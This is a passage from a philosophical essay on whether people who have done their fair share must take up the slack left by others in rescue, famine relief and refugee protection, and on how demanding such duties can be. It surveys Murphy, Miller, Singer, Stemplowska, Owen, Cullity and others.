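Readers disagree about whether Murphy thinks Jane must save the second child. Horton takes him to hold that she need not, while Kugelberg and Stemplowska say that he exempts some emergencies. The passage, as Lambeth and Berg report it, contains no exemption for emergencies as such. Murphy concedes that his principle does not match common-sense reactions to rescues, but he gives rescues no special status and treats them as one use among others for the sacrifice an agent owes. His principle can therefore require Jane to save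 the second child if doing so keeps her within the limit on her sacrifice. Horton is right if she has already reached that limit.

In DiGiovanni's version, Jane wades in and ruins her shoes, which would have happened even if she had rescued only the first child. If she can then pick up the second child without losing anything more, Murphy's principle requires her to. But suppose she is holding the first child in her right arm and wearing an expensive watch on her left wrist. Reaching for the second child will ruin the watch, which she would have kept under full compliance. If the limit on her sacrifice depends only on this episode, the principle permits her to let the second child drown.

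The limit covers everything that beneficence would cost Jane. Suppose that full compliance would have cost her £500 this year, including the shoes, and the watch is worth £150. If she has given up £200 so far, she would still be within the limit after losing the watch, so she must save the child unless the £150 would do more good elsewhere. If she has given up £450, losing the watch would take her over the limit, so she may leave without saving the child. And if the money could save more lives through a charity, the principle may require her to donate it and save neither child. Murphy points out that utilitarianism can require this too, so it is no reason to prefer utilitarianism to his view.

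Murphy then tries to explain our reaction to the Jane who goes home as a response to her "appalling character" and not to a wrong action. He argues that most rescues require little sacrifice and are likely to succeed, so people do well to have a settled habit of rescuing, and someone who could calmly leave the child lacks it. Berg replies that it is hard to see what makes her character appalling except that she has failed to do something she had to do. People can show a bad character without breaking a duty, for instance by privately enjoying a rival's bereavement. But that does nothing to the rival, whereas Jane has let a child die whom she could have saved for the price of a watch. We also don't feel the same horror at callous people who save both children, which makes the explanation from character less convincing.

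### Miller and the defaulter's responsibility

Miller gives a much less startling answer about Jane, because he separates what justice demands of her from what she ought to do out of humanity.

*The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* begins with one rescuer and one victim. The victim has a right to be rescued, and the rescuer has a duty of justice that other people may enforce. If a strong swimmer lounges on the beach while someone drowns, a bystander who can't swim may threaten to throw the swimmer's expensive camera into the sea. When there are several potential rescuers, they share the duty collectively until a fair procedure assigns each of them a part. From then on, justice requires each rescuer to do that part and no more. If some don't do their part, the others have a reason to do it for them, and sometimes a humanitarian duty.

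The argument depends on the claim that John's refusal does not transfer his part to Jane. He could have saved the child, and it is still his job to do so. If a man refuses to feed his children and a neighbour feeds them, feeding them does not become the neighbour's job. So the second child's right holds against John, and the bystander may threaten John's camera but not Jane's. Similarly, others could put pressure on a state that missed its target for cutting emissions, but they could not punish a state for refusing to go further once it had met its target. Blame differs too, and Berg cites Miller for the point that someone who does their fair share but leaves the rest undone is not responsible in the way that a defaulter is.

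This avoids Murphy's worst result, since Miller can say that Jane ought to go back for the second child. But on his view John's arrival oddly weakens that child's claim on Jane. If Jane had come to the pond alone and could easily have saved both children, each would seem to have had a right to be rescued by her. Once John takes responsibility for one of them and walks off, that child no longer has a right to Jane's help and can only appeal to her humanity. Miller allows that a rescuer who can save only one of two people wrongs neither by choosing, but Jane can save both. Miller can reply that the child has a claim against John instead, although that claim does little to help the child while John is walking away.

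Even if John remains responsible, Jane may be responsible too, because a second person can acquire a duty without the first losing it. Karnein's answer to both Murphy and Miller is roughly that what Jane owes the child is separate from her relationship to John.

### Cohen and the temptation to default

In *Who Is Starving Whom?*, Cohen considers the moral code that a community teaches its members. If the code requires those who give to cover for those who don't, someone inclined to give can keep his money and expect people "with tenderer consciences than himself" to make up the difference. The victims will be no worse off, so he has one less reason to give. If enough people think like this, the code will produce fewer contributors than one that requires only a fair share from each person. Cohen also refuses to hold people who have given their share in any way responsible for famine deaths,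 because he thinks blaming them would weaken everyone's motive to contribute at all.

The argument applies to people like a donor whose share is £100 and who would pay up to £150 to see the need met. If his default would leave the need unmet, he pays. If others will cover for him, he can keep the £100 without losing anything he cares about. Someone who cares only about his own money will default whether or not the moral code requires others to take up the slack, and someone who cares about being fair to the other donors will pay in both cases. Cohen's argument requires many people to fall between these two types. The experiments by Harrison and Hirshleifer give it some support, since players contributed least when another player could provide the good for everyone, but the experiments varied how contributions combined, not which moral rule the players had learned.

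Finley distinguishes what we can predict people will do from what we can require of them. On this distinction, a duty to take up slack gives nobody permission to leave it, so the reasoning of Cohen's tempted donor is no moral defence. The temptation may still be strong, and Finley takes no position on Cohen's point if it is merely psychological. He refers instead to Michael Ridge, who argues against Cohen's claim about perverse incentives in *Fairness and Non-Compliance*. Ridge also suggests that when nobody takes up the slack, the defaulter treats the unrescued person unfairly. If so, fairness counts against leaving the burden with the victim, as well as against passing it to someone who has already done their fair share.

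DiGiovanni disputes the psychology. He thinks that people who see others doing far more than their share may be moved to give, provided their money would still help. Singer relies on this effect when he encourages donors to make their gifts public. Both effects could be real, since donors may relax when they see that the need is nearly met but join in when they see generous neighbours and a large remaining need. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between the pond case and world poverty.

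DiGiovanni also raises a familiar objection to theories that justify rules by their results. If "do your fair share" is a good rule because following it does good, then we should add an exception wherever breaking it would do more good. With enough exceptions, the rule would become "do whatever is best," the demanding principle Cohen wanted to avoid. Cohen has a reasonable answer, because people would learn of the exceptions. The rule "do only your fair share, unless others default and lives are at stake" would again tempt the donor to default, with the assurance that others would take up the slack.

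That answer commits him to more than he may want. Potential defaulters do not care whether the people who cover for them act from duty or kindness, as long as the help is reliable. If dependable rescuers encourage default, a saint who always takes up the slack does as much harm as a code that requires it. DiGiovanni concludes that on Cohen's reasoning it would be wrong to do more than one's share, and thinks most moral philosophers would reject this. Cohen could say that occasional generosity does less damage than a public rule, which is probably true. But that is an argument about what a community should teach, and it has little bearing on Jane. John has already gone when she has to decide, and if nobody else hears that she went back for the second child, her doing so cannot tempt anyone to default.

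## The case for taking up the slack

John has left, and Jane can still reach the second child. The philosopher Garrett Cullity thinks she has the same reason to go back as she would have had if she had found that child alone, because the child desperately needs help and she can easily give it. Nearly everyone who holds the slack-taking view starts from a similar idea. They disagree about what else must be true before Jane has a duty, and about how much she must then do.

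### The £5 donor

Singer states his principle in two versions. The strong version holds that people ought to prevent anything bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. The qualified version covers only very bad things, and it doesn't require people to sacrifice anything morally significant. He thinks the qualified version is enough to require aid to East Bengal. Neither version makes the duty depend on what other people do. Singer defends this by imagining that he sees a child drowning in a pond, while other adults who are just as close have also noticed and are doing nothing. He admits that people feel less guilty about doing nothing when others do nothing too, but he thinks it absurd that the onlookers could reduce his obligation to wade in.

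He then considers a more plausible argument for doing less:

1. If everyone in my circumstances gave £5 to the relief fund, the refugees would have enough food, shelter and medical care.
2. I have no reason to give more than other people in my circumstances.
3. Therefore I have no obligation to give more than £5.

Singer accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion. The first premise is about what would happen if everyone gave, whereas the conclusion is about what I owe as things are. It follows only that if everyone gave £5, I would have no obligation to give more. Almost certainly, not everyone will give, so a donor who gives more than £5 will prevent more suffering than one who stops there. Singer puts the refugees' needs for a year at £464 million, which would take almost 93 million donors giving £5 each. If one in ten of those people gave, they would have to give £50 each, and if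 one in a hundred gave, £500.

This defeats the argument as it stands, but Murphy can repair it by adding the compliance condition as a premise. If a donor never owes more than she would if everyone gave, the conclusion follows even though hardly anyone gives. Singer's point about logic therefore doesn't settle the disagreement over that premise. He needs his own principle to reject the premise, and a defender of fair shares could reply that bearing an unfair burden is a morally significant sacrifice. That reply has some force against the qualified version of the principle, which excuses people from any such sacrifice, but much less against the strong version, because the unfairness of giving £50 instead of £5 would have to matter about as much as what happens to the refugees.

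If everyone follows Singer's advice, they may together give too much. Suppose that relief costs £1,000 and ten people can each spare £300. If each expects the others to give nothing and so gives £300, they raise £3,000, and two thirds of their sacrifice is wasted. Singer replies that this can happen only if people give at about the same time without expecting one another's gifts. Someone who knows that £900 has already come in owes at most £100. Singer concludes that if everyone does what they ought to do, the result cannot be worse than if everyone did less, although it can be worse if they do what they reasonably but mistakenly believe they ought to do. On his view, then, the less others give, the more a donor ought to give.

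This argument does not limit the donor to £50, even if £50 from each willing donor would cover the full cost. If some of the others fail to give, he has the same reason to keep giving. On the strong version, he should give until another pound would cause him or his dependants as much suffering as it would prevent in Bengal. On the qualified version he may stop sooner, but Singer does not say which sacrifices are morally significant.

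### Nine adults and a fallen tree

If a fallen tree had kept the other nine adults from the shore, nobody would have neglected their fair share. On what Kugelberg and Stemplowska call the "makes-no-difference view", the tenth adult has the same duty whether the nine left or the tree blocked them.

People with quite different moral theories can accept this. Act-consequentialists, who think people must always do whatever has the best results, treat the nine adults' departure as one more fact about what is now possible. Deontologists think other things matter besides results, and they usually allow people to refuse very large sacrifices. But they can say the tenth adult must keep rescuing as long as the sacrifice remains reasonable, and the size of the sacrifice does not depend on why she is alone. The others' departure can still affect her duty indirectly. One tired swimmer making ten rescues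 may suffer more than ten people making one each, so it may no longer be best, or reasonable, for her to save everyone. The same would be true if a fallen tree had kept the others from helping.

Anyone who holds the fair-share view has to treat the two cases differently. If the tree blocks the nine, they cannot help, so even under full compliance the tenth adult would have to do the whole rescue. If they leave by choice, her share remains one child. If she came ashore with the first child and found the others gone, she would have to find out why before she knew whether she had to go back in, although the reason makes no difference to the children or to the risk she would run. Victor Tadros has identified, and criticised, a compromise on which the others' default can require her to do more than her fair share, but less than an accident could. She might have to save all ten children if a tree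 fell, but only five if the others walked off. A defender of the compromise would still have to explain why people should treat the two cases differently and justify the number.

Miller replies that the nine adults, unlike trees, are moral agents who bear the responsibility for their failure, and he thinks it wrong to impose the burden of that failure on someone who has complied. Kugelberg and Stemplowska answer that we do not normally refuse to help people because someone else is responsible for their trouble. If an arsonist burns down a family's house, the neighbours can take the family in without denying that the arsonist is an agent. In another article, Stemplowska argues that calling people responsible can mean either that they behave well or that they are capable of fulfilling their duties and must answer for neglecting them. Someone who predicts that the nine adults will not come back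 denies only that they will behave well, so she can still hold them responsible, as Berg argued against Murphy.

Kugelberg and Stemplowska add a case that they owe to Tadros. Someone uses a rabid dog to infect five people, and five others catch rabies from a chance encounter with an infected dog. Some philosophers think the first five are worse off than the others because the attacker wronged them. Even so, all ten surely deserve an equal chance of prompt treatment. If being wronged does not raise a patient's priority, it is hard to see why it should lower it.

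The comparison with arson is limited, though, because the arsonist creates the need, whereas John refuses to help meet it. A defender of fair shares can agree that the neighbours must house the family between them and still deny that one neighbour must do more when another refuses. Kugelberg and Stemplowska also concede that requiring compliers to step in makes things somewhat better for defaulters and worse for compliers. So even if the nine adults make no difference to what the tenth must do, they have done her an injustice that a tree could not, and a theory has to account for it.

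### What Jane owes the child

In *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (The Journal of Philosophy, 2014), Anja Karnein agrees with Murphy that it is unfair if Jane has to save the second child as well, and with Miller that John remains responsible for that child. But she thinks neither point settles what Jane must do, because what people owe to a third party is a separate matter from their relations with the others who share the duty. Jane has a complaint against John, but the child has done nothing to her and cannot put the unfairness right.

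Joint debts can work in a similar way. Suppose two friends borrow £1,000 together under a contract that makes each liable for the whole sum. They agree to repay £500 each, but one disappears. The lender can demand £1,000 from the remaining friend, who can then pursue the other for £500. Neither his debt to her nor his unfair treatment of her gives her a defence against the lender. Jane never signed anything, so the comparison does not prove that she has such a duty. But it does show that it is coherent for a duty to be unfair to the person who bears it while someone else remains responsible. *Objectionable Obligations* defends the more general claim that a person can have a duty and also a moral complaint about being bound by it, and concentrates on duties that arise from unjust institutions.

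Most defenders of the slack-taking view admit that the unfairness counts against the duty but argue that the victims' needs outweigh it. Horton takes something like this position. As Finley describes it, Jane's objection grows stronger as she takes up more slack, and past a certain level of sacrifice it counts against the duty along with the sacrifice itself. On Karnein's view, the unfairness doesn't affect how much Jane must sacrifice. Suppose that anyone who finds a child alone in the water must accept a loss of up to £500 to save it, and that saving the second child would cost Jane £450. On the weighing view, the unfairness might lower her limit to £400, and she would not have to save the child. On Karnein's view the limit would stay at £500, so she would. The unfairness would matter afterwards, when she asked John to compensate her. Finley leans towards Karnein here, and thinks the unfairness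 helps to determine what defaulters owe.

Finley also gives an account of responsibility that supports Karnein against Miller. Suppose that fifty strong swimmers watch a child drown. Each could easily have saved the child and has fully failed it, so none can claim to bear only a fiftieth of the blame. Finley concludes that there is no limit to the wrongdoing that a single emergency can produce, and credits Karnein with a similar conclusion. We can therefore blame John without excusing Jane, whereas if each death carried a fixed amount of responsibility, John's bearing all of it would leave none for her.

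Karnein claims only that the duty exists in a number of circumstances. Her argument requires that the members of a group owe something to someone outside it. If two friends are restoring a boat for their own use and one gives up, the other has a complaint, but she does not owe it to anybody else to finish the boat. The argument also requires that Jane's duty to the child did not come entirely from how she and John divided the work. Miller would say it did, because he thinks a fair division turns the child's claim on both adults into a claim of justice on one of them. Karnein's position is therefore most convincing where the child would have had the same claim on Jane if John had never been there.

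Climate change is a harder case than the pond because it is less clear who owes what to whom, but some writers on it also separate the question of whether to step in from the question of whether doing so is fair. *Stepping in for the Polluters?* (2011) argues that countries have a *pro tanto* reason, one that other reasons may outweigh, to make up for others' failure to cut emissions, since dangerous climate change violates human rights. It grants that this is unfair to the countries that step in. *A Changing Moral Climate* goes further, arguing that agents must take up the slack in closing the emissions gap, the difference between the cuts needed and those countries are making. It rejects the objection from unfairness but adds that fairness should be restored in the long run.

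Under Karnein's separation, a complier cannot reduce her duty on the ground that others have treated her unfairly. The separation does not determine how much she must do, but any limit on her duty has to come from the burden the work would place on her.

### When to work out the shares

Murphy would deny that Jane's duty to the child can be separated from her share of the work, because he thinks the duty belongs to the group. To work out one person's part, we need to know the whole task and who will share it, so we have to choose a moment at which to divide it. Kugelberg and Stemplowska call this moment T1. If T1 is when ten adults are standing round the pond, each has a duty to save one child, and each still has exactly that duty after some of the others leave.

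We could keep most of this picture and divide the task again whenever someone defaults. If five of the ten adults leave, the other five would each have to save two children. The duty would still belong to the group and the division among those who remain would still be fair, but those who comply would have to take up the slack. Murphy rejects this, so he needs a reason to prefer the original division to a later one.

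The choice of T1 is hard to justify even at the pond. In Kugelberg and Stemplowska's example, one adult arrives at 10.05 and nine more follow at twenty-second intervals. The first adult's share is all ten children at 10.05, five when the second adult arrives, and one when the tenth arrives at 10.08. If we fix the shares at 10.05, the first adult has to save everyone while the other nine stand by. If we wait until everyone has arrived, nobody has a share during the three minutes when the children most need help. In practice, we would keep adjusting the shares as people arrived, and it is not obvious why we should stop adjusting them when people leave.

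Murphy's phrase "from now on" sharpens the problem. On his principle, Jane need not sacrifice more than she would if everyone complied from now on. While John is still on the bank, full compliance would mean that he saves the second child, so Jane could keep her watch dry. Once he has driven too far away to get back in time, it would mean that Jane saves the child, because nobody else can. If she applies the test again then, she must ruin the watch. The principle gives the answer Murphy wants only if she keeps applying it as of the moment before John left.

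We also can't avoid the problem by going back to a time when everyone complied, since there was never such a time. Stemplowska adds that nobody could work out what our problems and duties would be now if everyone had always done their duty. The political philosopher David Owen makes a related objection to Miller. Most refugees exist because some state has failed in its duty to protect people. If a state's only duty of justice is its fair share under full compliance, then a state that protects its own residents and respects everyone else's rights seems to have done its share already. It would then have no duty of justice to refugees, but Miller thinks states do have such duties. Miller could reply that he is only asking how states that can help should divide the existing need, whatever caused it. But then he is allowing some states' wrongdoing to increase what the others owe, at least until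 the division is made.

Stemplowska uses children orphaned by murder to make the same point. No decent person thinks that bystanders have a duty to help orphans whose parents died of an illness but none to help those whose parents were killed. Any plausible duty to help therefore allows wrongdoers to add to the burdens of innocent people. Murphy can accept this, just as he can accept that outsiders must help to replace burned crops. He would deny that neighbours must make up for the refusal of the orphans' rich uncle, who, like the hoarders, shares the duty to help. Yet the murderer and the uncle have both acted wrongly and left the children in need of a home. Murphy's reason for treating them differently depends on seeing the uncle as a partner in a joint project, a view that Berg and Lambeth question.

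In a further case, which Kugelberg and Stemplowska credit to Tadros, one of the ten adults saves all ten children at no noticeable cost to herself. If other people's actions cannot change what anyone owes, the other nine still have a duty to save one child each, although no children are left in the pond. The natural reply is that their duties have lapsed because nobody can perform them any longer, just as they would have if the children had climbed out by themselves. But then what a person owes depends partly on what remains to be done after others have acted, as the slack-taking view says. Saying that the nine now owe the rescuer compensation would not help, because the rescue cost her nothing. Even if it had cost her something, they would owe the money to her, whereas they owed the rescues to the children.

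Stemplowska regards this as a decisive argument against fixing shares once and for all. It does less damage to a fair-share view that only sets a maximum, as Murphy's does. A maximum lets a duty shrink when others do more but stops it from growing when they do less. Murphy can justify this difference by saying that only the heavier burden is unfair. The same reply works against another of Stemplowska's comparisons. Someone who sees a guest poison a glass must not hand it to a thirsty person, although she could have done so had it been clean. The guest's wrongdoing changes what she must do but does not require her to sacrifice more.

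The case of the lone rescuer shows that duties respond to what other people do, but it leaves open whether they can grow without limit when others do less. *The limits of nonideal duties* (2024) defends Murphy on this point. It argues that three common objections to his account fail, that fair shares can support duties to third parties at least as extensive as a duty to take up slack, and that defenders of slack-taking tend not to say where that duty ends. Mulgan observes that under full compliance people would keep giving until it hurt them as much as it helped others, which suggests how a fair share could be that large.

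### Dire need

Stemplowska's positive argument covers only people in dire need, and it does not depend on when anyone works out the shares. She argues that if Jane can save such a person, her only defence for not doing so is that the burden would be unreasonably heavy. Suppose it would be reasonable to expect Jane to ruin a £150 watch if she were the only adult at the pond. John's departure makes the division of burdens between them unfair, but it does not make the watch more expensive, and Stemplowska denies that the unfairness can by itself make an acceptable burden unreasonable. A group should therefore ask first what would meet the need, and then which way of meeting it is fairest.

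A defender of fair shares could answer that we do judge burdens by more than their size. If a friend leaves a restaurant without paying, someone who has paid her own part may reasonably refuse to pay his £20, even if she would happily lend £20 to a stranger. But the restaurant owner is not in dire need. When a life depends on the £20, the refusal no longer seems reasonable, and Stemplowska claims there is a duty only in cases of this kind.

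Stemplowska's argument also differs from Ridge's suggestion, which rests on fairness to the victims and which she thinks may help with lesser needs. If fairness were the only reason to take up the slack, we might expect Jane and the child to split the loss John caused, since both are innocent. Stemplowska would put all of it on Jane, provided Jane can reasonably bear it, and she reaches this result without comparing Jane's burden with the child's.

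Fukuma (2022), in *Should We Take Up the Slack?*, objects that Stemplowska's case then depends on which costs are reasonable, which she does not specify. In his example, three boys are drowning and two of the three adults nearby refuse to help. The remaining adult can save one boy and only get her clothes wet. Saving another will probably be harder, and she might drown trying to save the third. Fukuma infers that even if a fair share is a reasonable burden, taking up the slack is not. He calls it an "arbitrary" duty. Nobody may force someone who has done her fair share to take up the slack. She may decide for herself, but others can ask for her reasons and blame her if those reasons are poor.

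The growing burden of repeated rescues is a good reason to let a rescuer stop at some point, but it does not justify letting her choose whether to start taking up the slack, because the second rescue may still be safe and easy, as it is for Jane. Fukuma's own discussion of world poverty also supports a duty to take up the slack. He imagines that poverty would end if everyone in rich countries gave 5 per cent of their income, but that some very rich people give nothing. He then applies T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which people should follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject. This test supports the duty because those who give more lose only some of their wealth, while the poor may lose their lives. Fukuma still prefers his own view, partly because he thinks Scanlon's theory cannot set an appropriate upper limit on what donors must give. Stemplowska deliberately leaves that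 limit open and says her argument is compatible with a range of answers.

### Groups that fail to enforce the duty

Jane and John met by chance, and neither could make the other stay. But many groups that share a duty could have arranged to enforce it. In *‘Taking up the Slack’ in the Context of Refugee Protection*, Owen (2018) argues that members of such a group can owe more than their fair share because of what the group has failed to do.

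Owen imagines a neighbourhood with a swimming spot where unsupervised children regularly get into difficulty. The neighbours could require every adult to take lifesaving classes and join a rota, and they have the power to penalise people who don't do their part, but they choose not to use it. One day, thirty children are drowning and five equally able trained adults are present. Each should save six. Bert, Charlie and Doug save four each and go home, which leaves eighteen children for Alf and Ed. Owen thinks Alf and Ed must now save nine each, unless this would put their own lives at unreasonable risk. They belong to the community that let the other three leave without penalty, so the others' departure is their concern too.

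Owen also argues that, whatever Alf and Ed chose, the neighbours owe the children a duty as a group, and the group must see that its members perform it. If Alf and Ed stop after six rescues each, the six remaining children die because the group failed. Owen thinks the burden of that failure should fall on the group that owed the duty, not on the people to whom it was owed. He also holds that a duty to put something right is a duty to do so effectively. If someone needs a partner to carry out such a duty and chooses a notoriously unreliable one over a reliable one, she cannot excuse the failure by saying that she did her half.

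One of these two reasons weakens if Alf spent years campaigning for penalties and lost every vote, because it would be harsh to hold him responsible for a decision he opposed. The other still applies, since someone must bear the burden of that decision and he is better able to bear it than a drowning child is. Stemplowska thinks the duty rests almost entirely on this second reason. A group that can enforce its rules can rescue more people, but the reason to rescue them is that they are in dire need. If their need were not enough, she argues, Alf would owe any extra duty to his neighbours rather than to the children.

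Miller accepts something like Owen's conclusion for teams. When people form a real team and take on a task, he allows that members may have a duty of justice to finish it if others drop out, but he denies that states dealing with refugees are such a team. Owen replies that states have signed the 1951 Refugee Convention, which forbids them to return refugees to danger and sets no limit on how many people the rule covers. By signing, they agreed to put protection ahead of a fair division of the work. This agreement does not bind states that have not signed, and it covers only people who reach a state's territory or border, so it supports a narrower duty than Owen's.

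Matthias Hoesch defends a position between Miller's and Owen's. On his view, a state that has done its fair share must still accept refugees who reach its border if it cannot send them somewhere safe. But it may use border policies to keep arrivals down to its fair share, as long as it does not force other states to take on more than it does. Stemplowska objects with an example. She imagines a lake divided into ten zones, each with its own rescuer, who must save anyone who reaches it. On Hoesch's view, or at least on a harsh reading of it, a rescuer who has saved one person could fence off his zone while the other zones remain open, even if he knew that the other nine rescuers would save nobody. Owen adds that Hoesch's rule favours states far from the crisis, because a state next to a collapsing country cannot easily stop people from reaching it and so cannot use the permission.

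Owen and Hoesch also disagree about how compliers should share the slack. In Owen's example, five states with equal capacities need to protect thirty units of refugees, so the fair share is six. State A, which borders the country the refugees are fleeing, has taken in twelve. E has taken in six, and B, C and D have taken in four each and will accept no more. Owen thinks that E must take three from A, so that each protects nine. Hoesch replies that this would reduce inequality between A and E but increase inequality between E and the defaulters. The five states' distances from six do add up to twelve units both before and after the transfer. Owen answers that each extra unit strains a country's public services more than the last one did. If strain grew with the square of the number protected, for instance, A and E would together bear 180 units of strain before the transfer (144 and 36) and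 162 afterwards (81 each).

Hoesch has a stronger point about who may force E to help. Most states do less than their fair share, and he asks why a collective made up largely of such states should have the right to coerce one that has done its part. Owen accepts that this objection is reasonable under current conditions, but he thinks E still has the duty. Moen (2022), in *Ideal Theory and Its Fairness Role*, defends a limit on institutions that also favours compliers. Under this limit, institutions may not take away basic rights, liberties or opportunities that people would have if everyone complied. Yet he grants that the need for some people to take up others' slack is a good reason to restrict the limit.

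Owen's account gives compliers a way to divide the slack, which Singer, Karnein and Stemplowska do not try to provide. But the amount it assigns to each complier depends on how many of them keep going. If Ed goes home after saving six children, the number Alf has to save rises from nine to twelve, and if Ed never enters the water, it rises to eighteen. Owen says there is a limit on how much the duty can demand of Alf, but not where it lies.

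## How much more can be demanded

Owen lets Alf stop rescuing children once another rescue would put his own life at unreasonable risk. But a duty can ask too much of someone without putting her in danger. A donor to famine relief who keeps making up for other people's refusals could end up giving away almost everything she owns. Philosophers call the amount of sacrifice a moral principle requires its *demandingness*. Cullity (2009), in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, distinguishes the breadth of a principle's demands, which is how much of a person's life they reach into, from their depth, which is how much of her own welfare she must give up. Both can increase when other people neglect their share. If four of the five people on a lifeguard rota stop turning up, the fifth has to be on the beach every day, and she may lose her job as a result.

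### Giving until it hurts as much as it helps

Singer thinks the donor should give away almost everything, stopping only when giving more would hurt as much as it helps, which he calls the level of marginal utility. This follows from the strong version of his principle, which he thinks is correct. He offered the qualified version only to show that even people who reject the strong one would have to change how they live. Singer accepts that the donor would end up in much the same material conditions as a Bengali refugee, and that people ought to be working full time to relieve suffering. He makes an allowance only for exhaustion, because someone who wears herself out will help less.

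The strong principle therefore has a stopping point, but it comes later when others fail to give. When many people have given and only minor needs remain, another £100 relieves little suffering, so the donor may stop while she is still fairly comfortable. When hardly anyone has given, the same £100 might keep a family alive, and she must keep giving until losing another £100 would hurt her own family as much as it would help the recipients.

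The qualified version might let her stop sooner, but Singer did not discuss whether reducing her family to poverty would count as a morally significant sacrifice, because he saw no good reason to prefer this version. He was confident only that she would have to give up spending on trivia, and that if people did this the consumer society would slow down and might disappear. He also thought there was a limit to what a whole country should give away. If giving 40 per cent of national income shrank an economy from 100 to 60, for example, the country would give 24, when it could have given 25 by stopping at 25 per cent of the larger economy. But this limit does not reduce what a donor owes when her neighbours give little, because one person's gifts cannot slow an economy. She may therefore owe a larger percentage of her income than she would if everyone gave.

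According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, Singer kept his strong principle but later suggested that it might be more productive to ask the public for a percentage of their income, such as 10 per cent. His 1972 essay had already separated what we should require of others from what we ourselves ought to do. Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson had argued that people will stop obeying a moral code altogether if it requires far more than they can manage, and Singer replied that this bears only on what to require of others. A donor who gives 10 per cent has therefore not necessarily done enough. The figure also stays the same however few other people give, so a donor who treated it as the limit of her duty would in effect be following a fair-share view.

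### Weights and ceilings

Cullity thinks the problem Singer raises does not depend on counting everyone's interests equally, as utilitarians do. It arises even if we believe only that a person must save a life when doing so requires almost no sacrifice from her. So many people are in desperate need that the same reasoning applies again as soon as she has acted on it. A sacrifice of £20 may be trivial, but five hundred of them come to £10,000.

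Samuel Scheffler proposed letting people give extra weight to their own interests. In *Give Till It Hurts?*, Noggle works out how much extra weight they would need. Suppose that learning the guitar matters a quarter as much to him as his own eyesight, and that lessons would cost $5,000. The same money would treat 2,500 people for trachoma, an infection that can cause blindness, at $2 each. To justify buying the lessons, he would have to count his own interests as ten thousand times as important as theirs. But that weight would also let him refuse to spend a dollar on water to put out a fire about to ruin a stranger's $10,000 car, so no weight gives an acceptable answer in both cases.

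A ceiling, by contrast, counts what a person has already given. Once her total sacrifice reaches a certain level, beneficence cannot require her to give more. *Give Till It Hurts?* raises a problem for every ceiling of this kind. Alice has reached hers when she finds a child in trouble in a pond. She could wade in and save him and only dirty her clothes, but the ceiling permits her to walk past. Brad Hooker, who thinks beneficence can require a significant total sacrifice but no more, admits that such a limit can sound mean. He accepts it because he sees no other way to keep morality from being outrageously demanding.

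Cullity also favours a limit on the total, and he answers that Alice can save the child and deduct the cost of her clothes from next month's donation. Noggle replies that this works only if she still has donations to make. She might already have given a large inheritance to UNICEF, or worked for Médecins Sans Frontières for twenty years.

Noggle would drop the ceiling and treat beneficence as an imperfect duty, which for him means a duty to adopt an end. He compares it to a woman's project of restoring her bungalow. She can pass up good opportunities to work on the house and still be committed to restoring it, but if she never works on it, we will doubt that she cares. Noggle thinks the welfare of others should be one of a person's fundamental projects, so that she can never say she has finished with it. This avoids the worst result for Alice, but it gives little guidance to someone taking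 up slack. If Alf has saved seven children, he has shown he is committed to helping, but he still doesn't know whether he must save an eighth.

The limit may also depend on the kind of duty. Valentini imagines that Jenny runs a company that delivers food to disabled people, and that Carl is a customer who has paid and depends on the service. In another version, he is a malnourished stranger whom Jenny meets abroad. Jenny acts wrongly in both versions if she leaves him hungry, but Valentini thinks her duty to the customer is more stringent, because he can demand food that is already his by right, while the stranger can only ask her to share what is hers. If this is correct, a complier who has agreed to cover for absent colleagues may have to bear a heavier burden than a passer-by would to meet the same need.

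### Murphy's doubts about a fixed limit

A limit on how much can be demanded of us is of no use until someone specifies it. In *Help and beneficence*, Murphy (1998) says that anyone who thinks we must help strangers faces an intractable problem in deciding how much we must sacrifice. We could avoid the problem by saying that people must help only those with whom they have some special relation, but then nobody would have to save a stranger's life, even when it was easy.

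Murphy claimed that complaints about excessive demands mostly endorse the status quo, and this led him to deny that the extent of moral demands is a general problem. Singer had already noticed how much the status quo affects these judgements. Where people regard a rich man who gives away 5 per cent of his income as very generous, they will think it absurd to suggest that everyone should give half. If their sense of what is excessive depends on what their neighbours do, it is poor evidence of where the limit lies. This is especially so under partial compliance, because when many people neglect their share, the standard for judging that a complier has done enough falls.

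Berkey (2012), in *Against Moderate Morality*, argues that philosophers who favour moderate demands are committed to more than they think. Most of them believe that in a just society everyone would have a sufficient minimum of resources. Berkey adds the principle that people have a collective obligation to end injustice. He concludes that securing even this minimum, and only within the United States, would require far larger sacrifices from typical well-off people than common-sense morality does. To the objection that the super-rich should pay for everything, he replies that just removing the clearest deprivation would take a large percentage of their income. He also sees no way to justify putting the whole burden on them without also justifying a much more equal society, which would cost the merely well-off a good deal too.

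A ceiling also burdens the people it leaves without help. *The Demandingness Objection*, part of an online introduction to utilitarianism, illustrates this with a case from the philosopher David Sobel. Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a reduced but decent life with one, and Sally will die unless she gets one of them. Many people think it would be too demanding to require Joe to give her a kidney. But Sally would lose much more by dying than Joe would by giving it, so the size of the loss alone cannot justify their view. They must also believe that a sacrifice a principle requires of one person matters more than a harm it allows another to suffer. They may be right, but they have to defend that belief. The same applies to a complier who stops at a ceiling, since the unrescued child suffers when she stops.

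These points make it hard to defend an exact figure, but they do not show that there is no limit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant thought that we cannot say in the abstract how far the duty to help others extends, but that nobody has an unlimited duty. Similarly, we cannot say exactly how many hours of work a day are too many, but we know that eighteen are. Alf can be sure that he must go back for a seventh child and that he need not keep swimming until he drowns, while being unsure about the ninth. Murphy's doubts are most damaging to someone who needs to justify a precise limit to the next person waiting for help.

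### The goods that make a life worth saving

Cullity tries to find the limit within the duty to help, instead of setting other considerations against it. He calls this an argument from presupposition, and it has five steps:

1. If it would be wrong for someone to have something, her interest in having it cannot by itself give others a duty to help her get it. A warm coat would be good for you if you are cold, but that gives me no duty to bring you a coat that belongs to someone else.
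2. People's interests in friendship, achievement, enjoyment and personal projects do give others duties to help them. These goods are also much of the reason why it is good for them to have their lives saved.
3. It therefore cannot be wrong for the people we help to pursue these goods.
4. If it is not wrong for them, it is not wrong for us either.
5. The duty to help therefore cannot require us to give up pursuing these goods ourselves.

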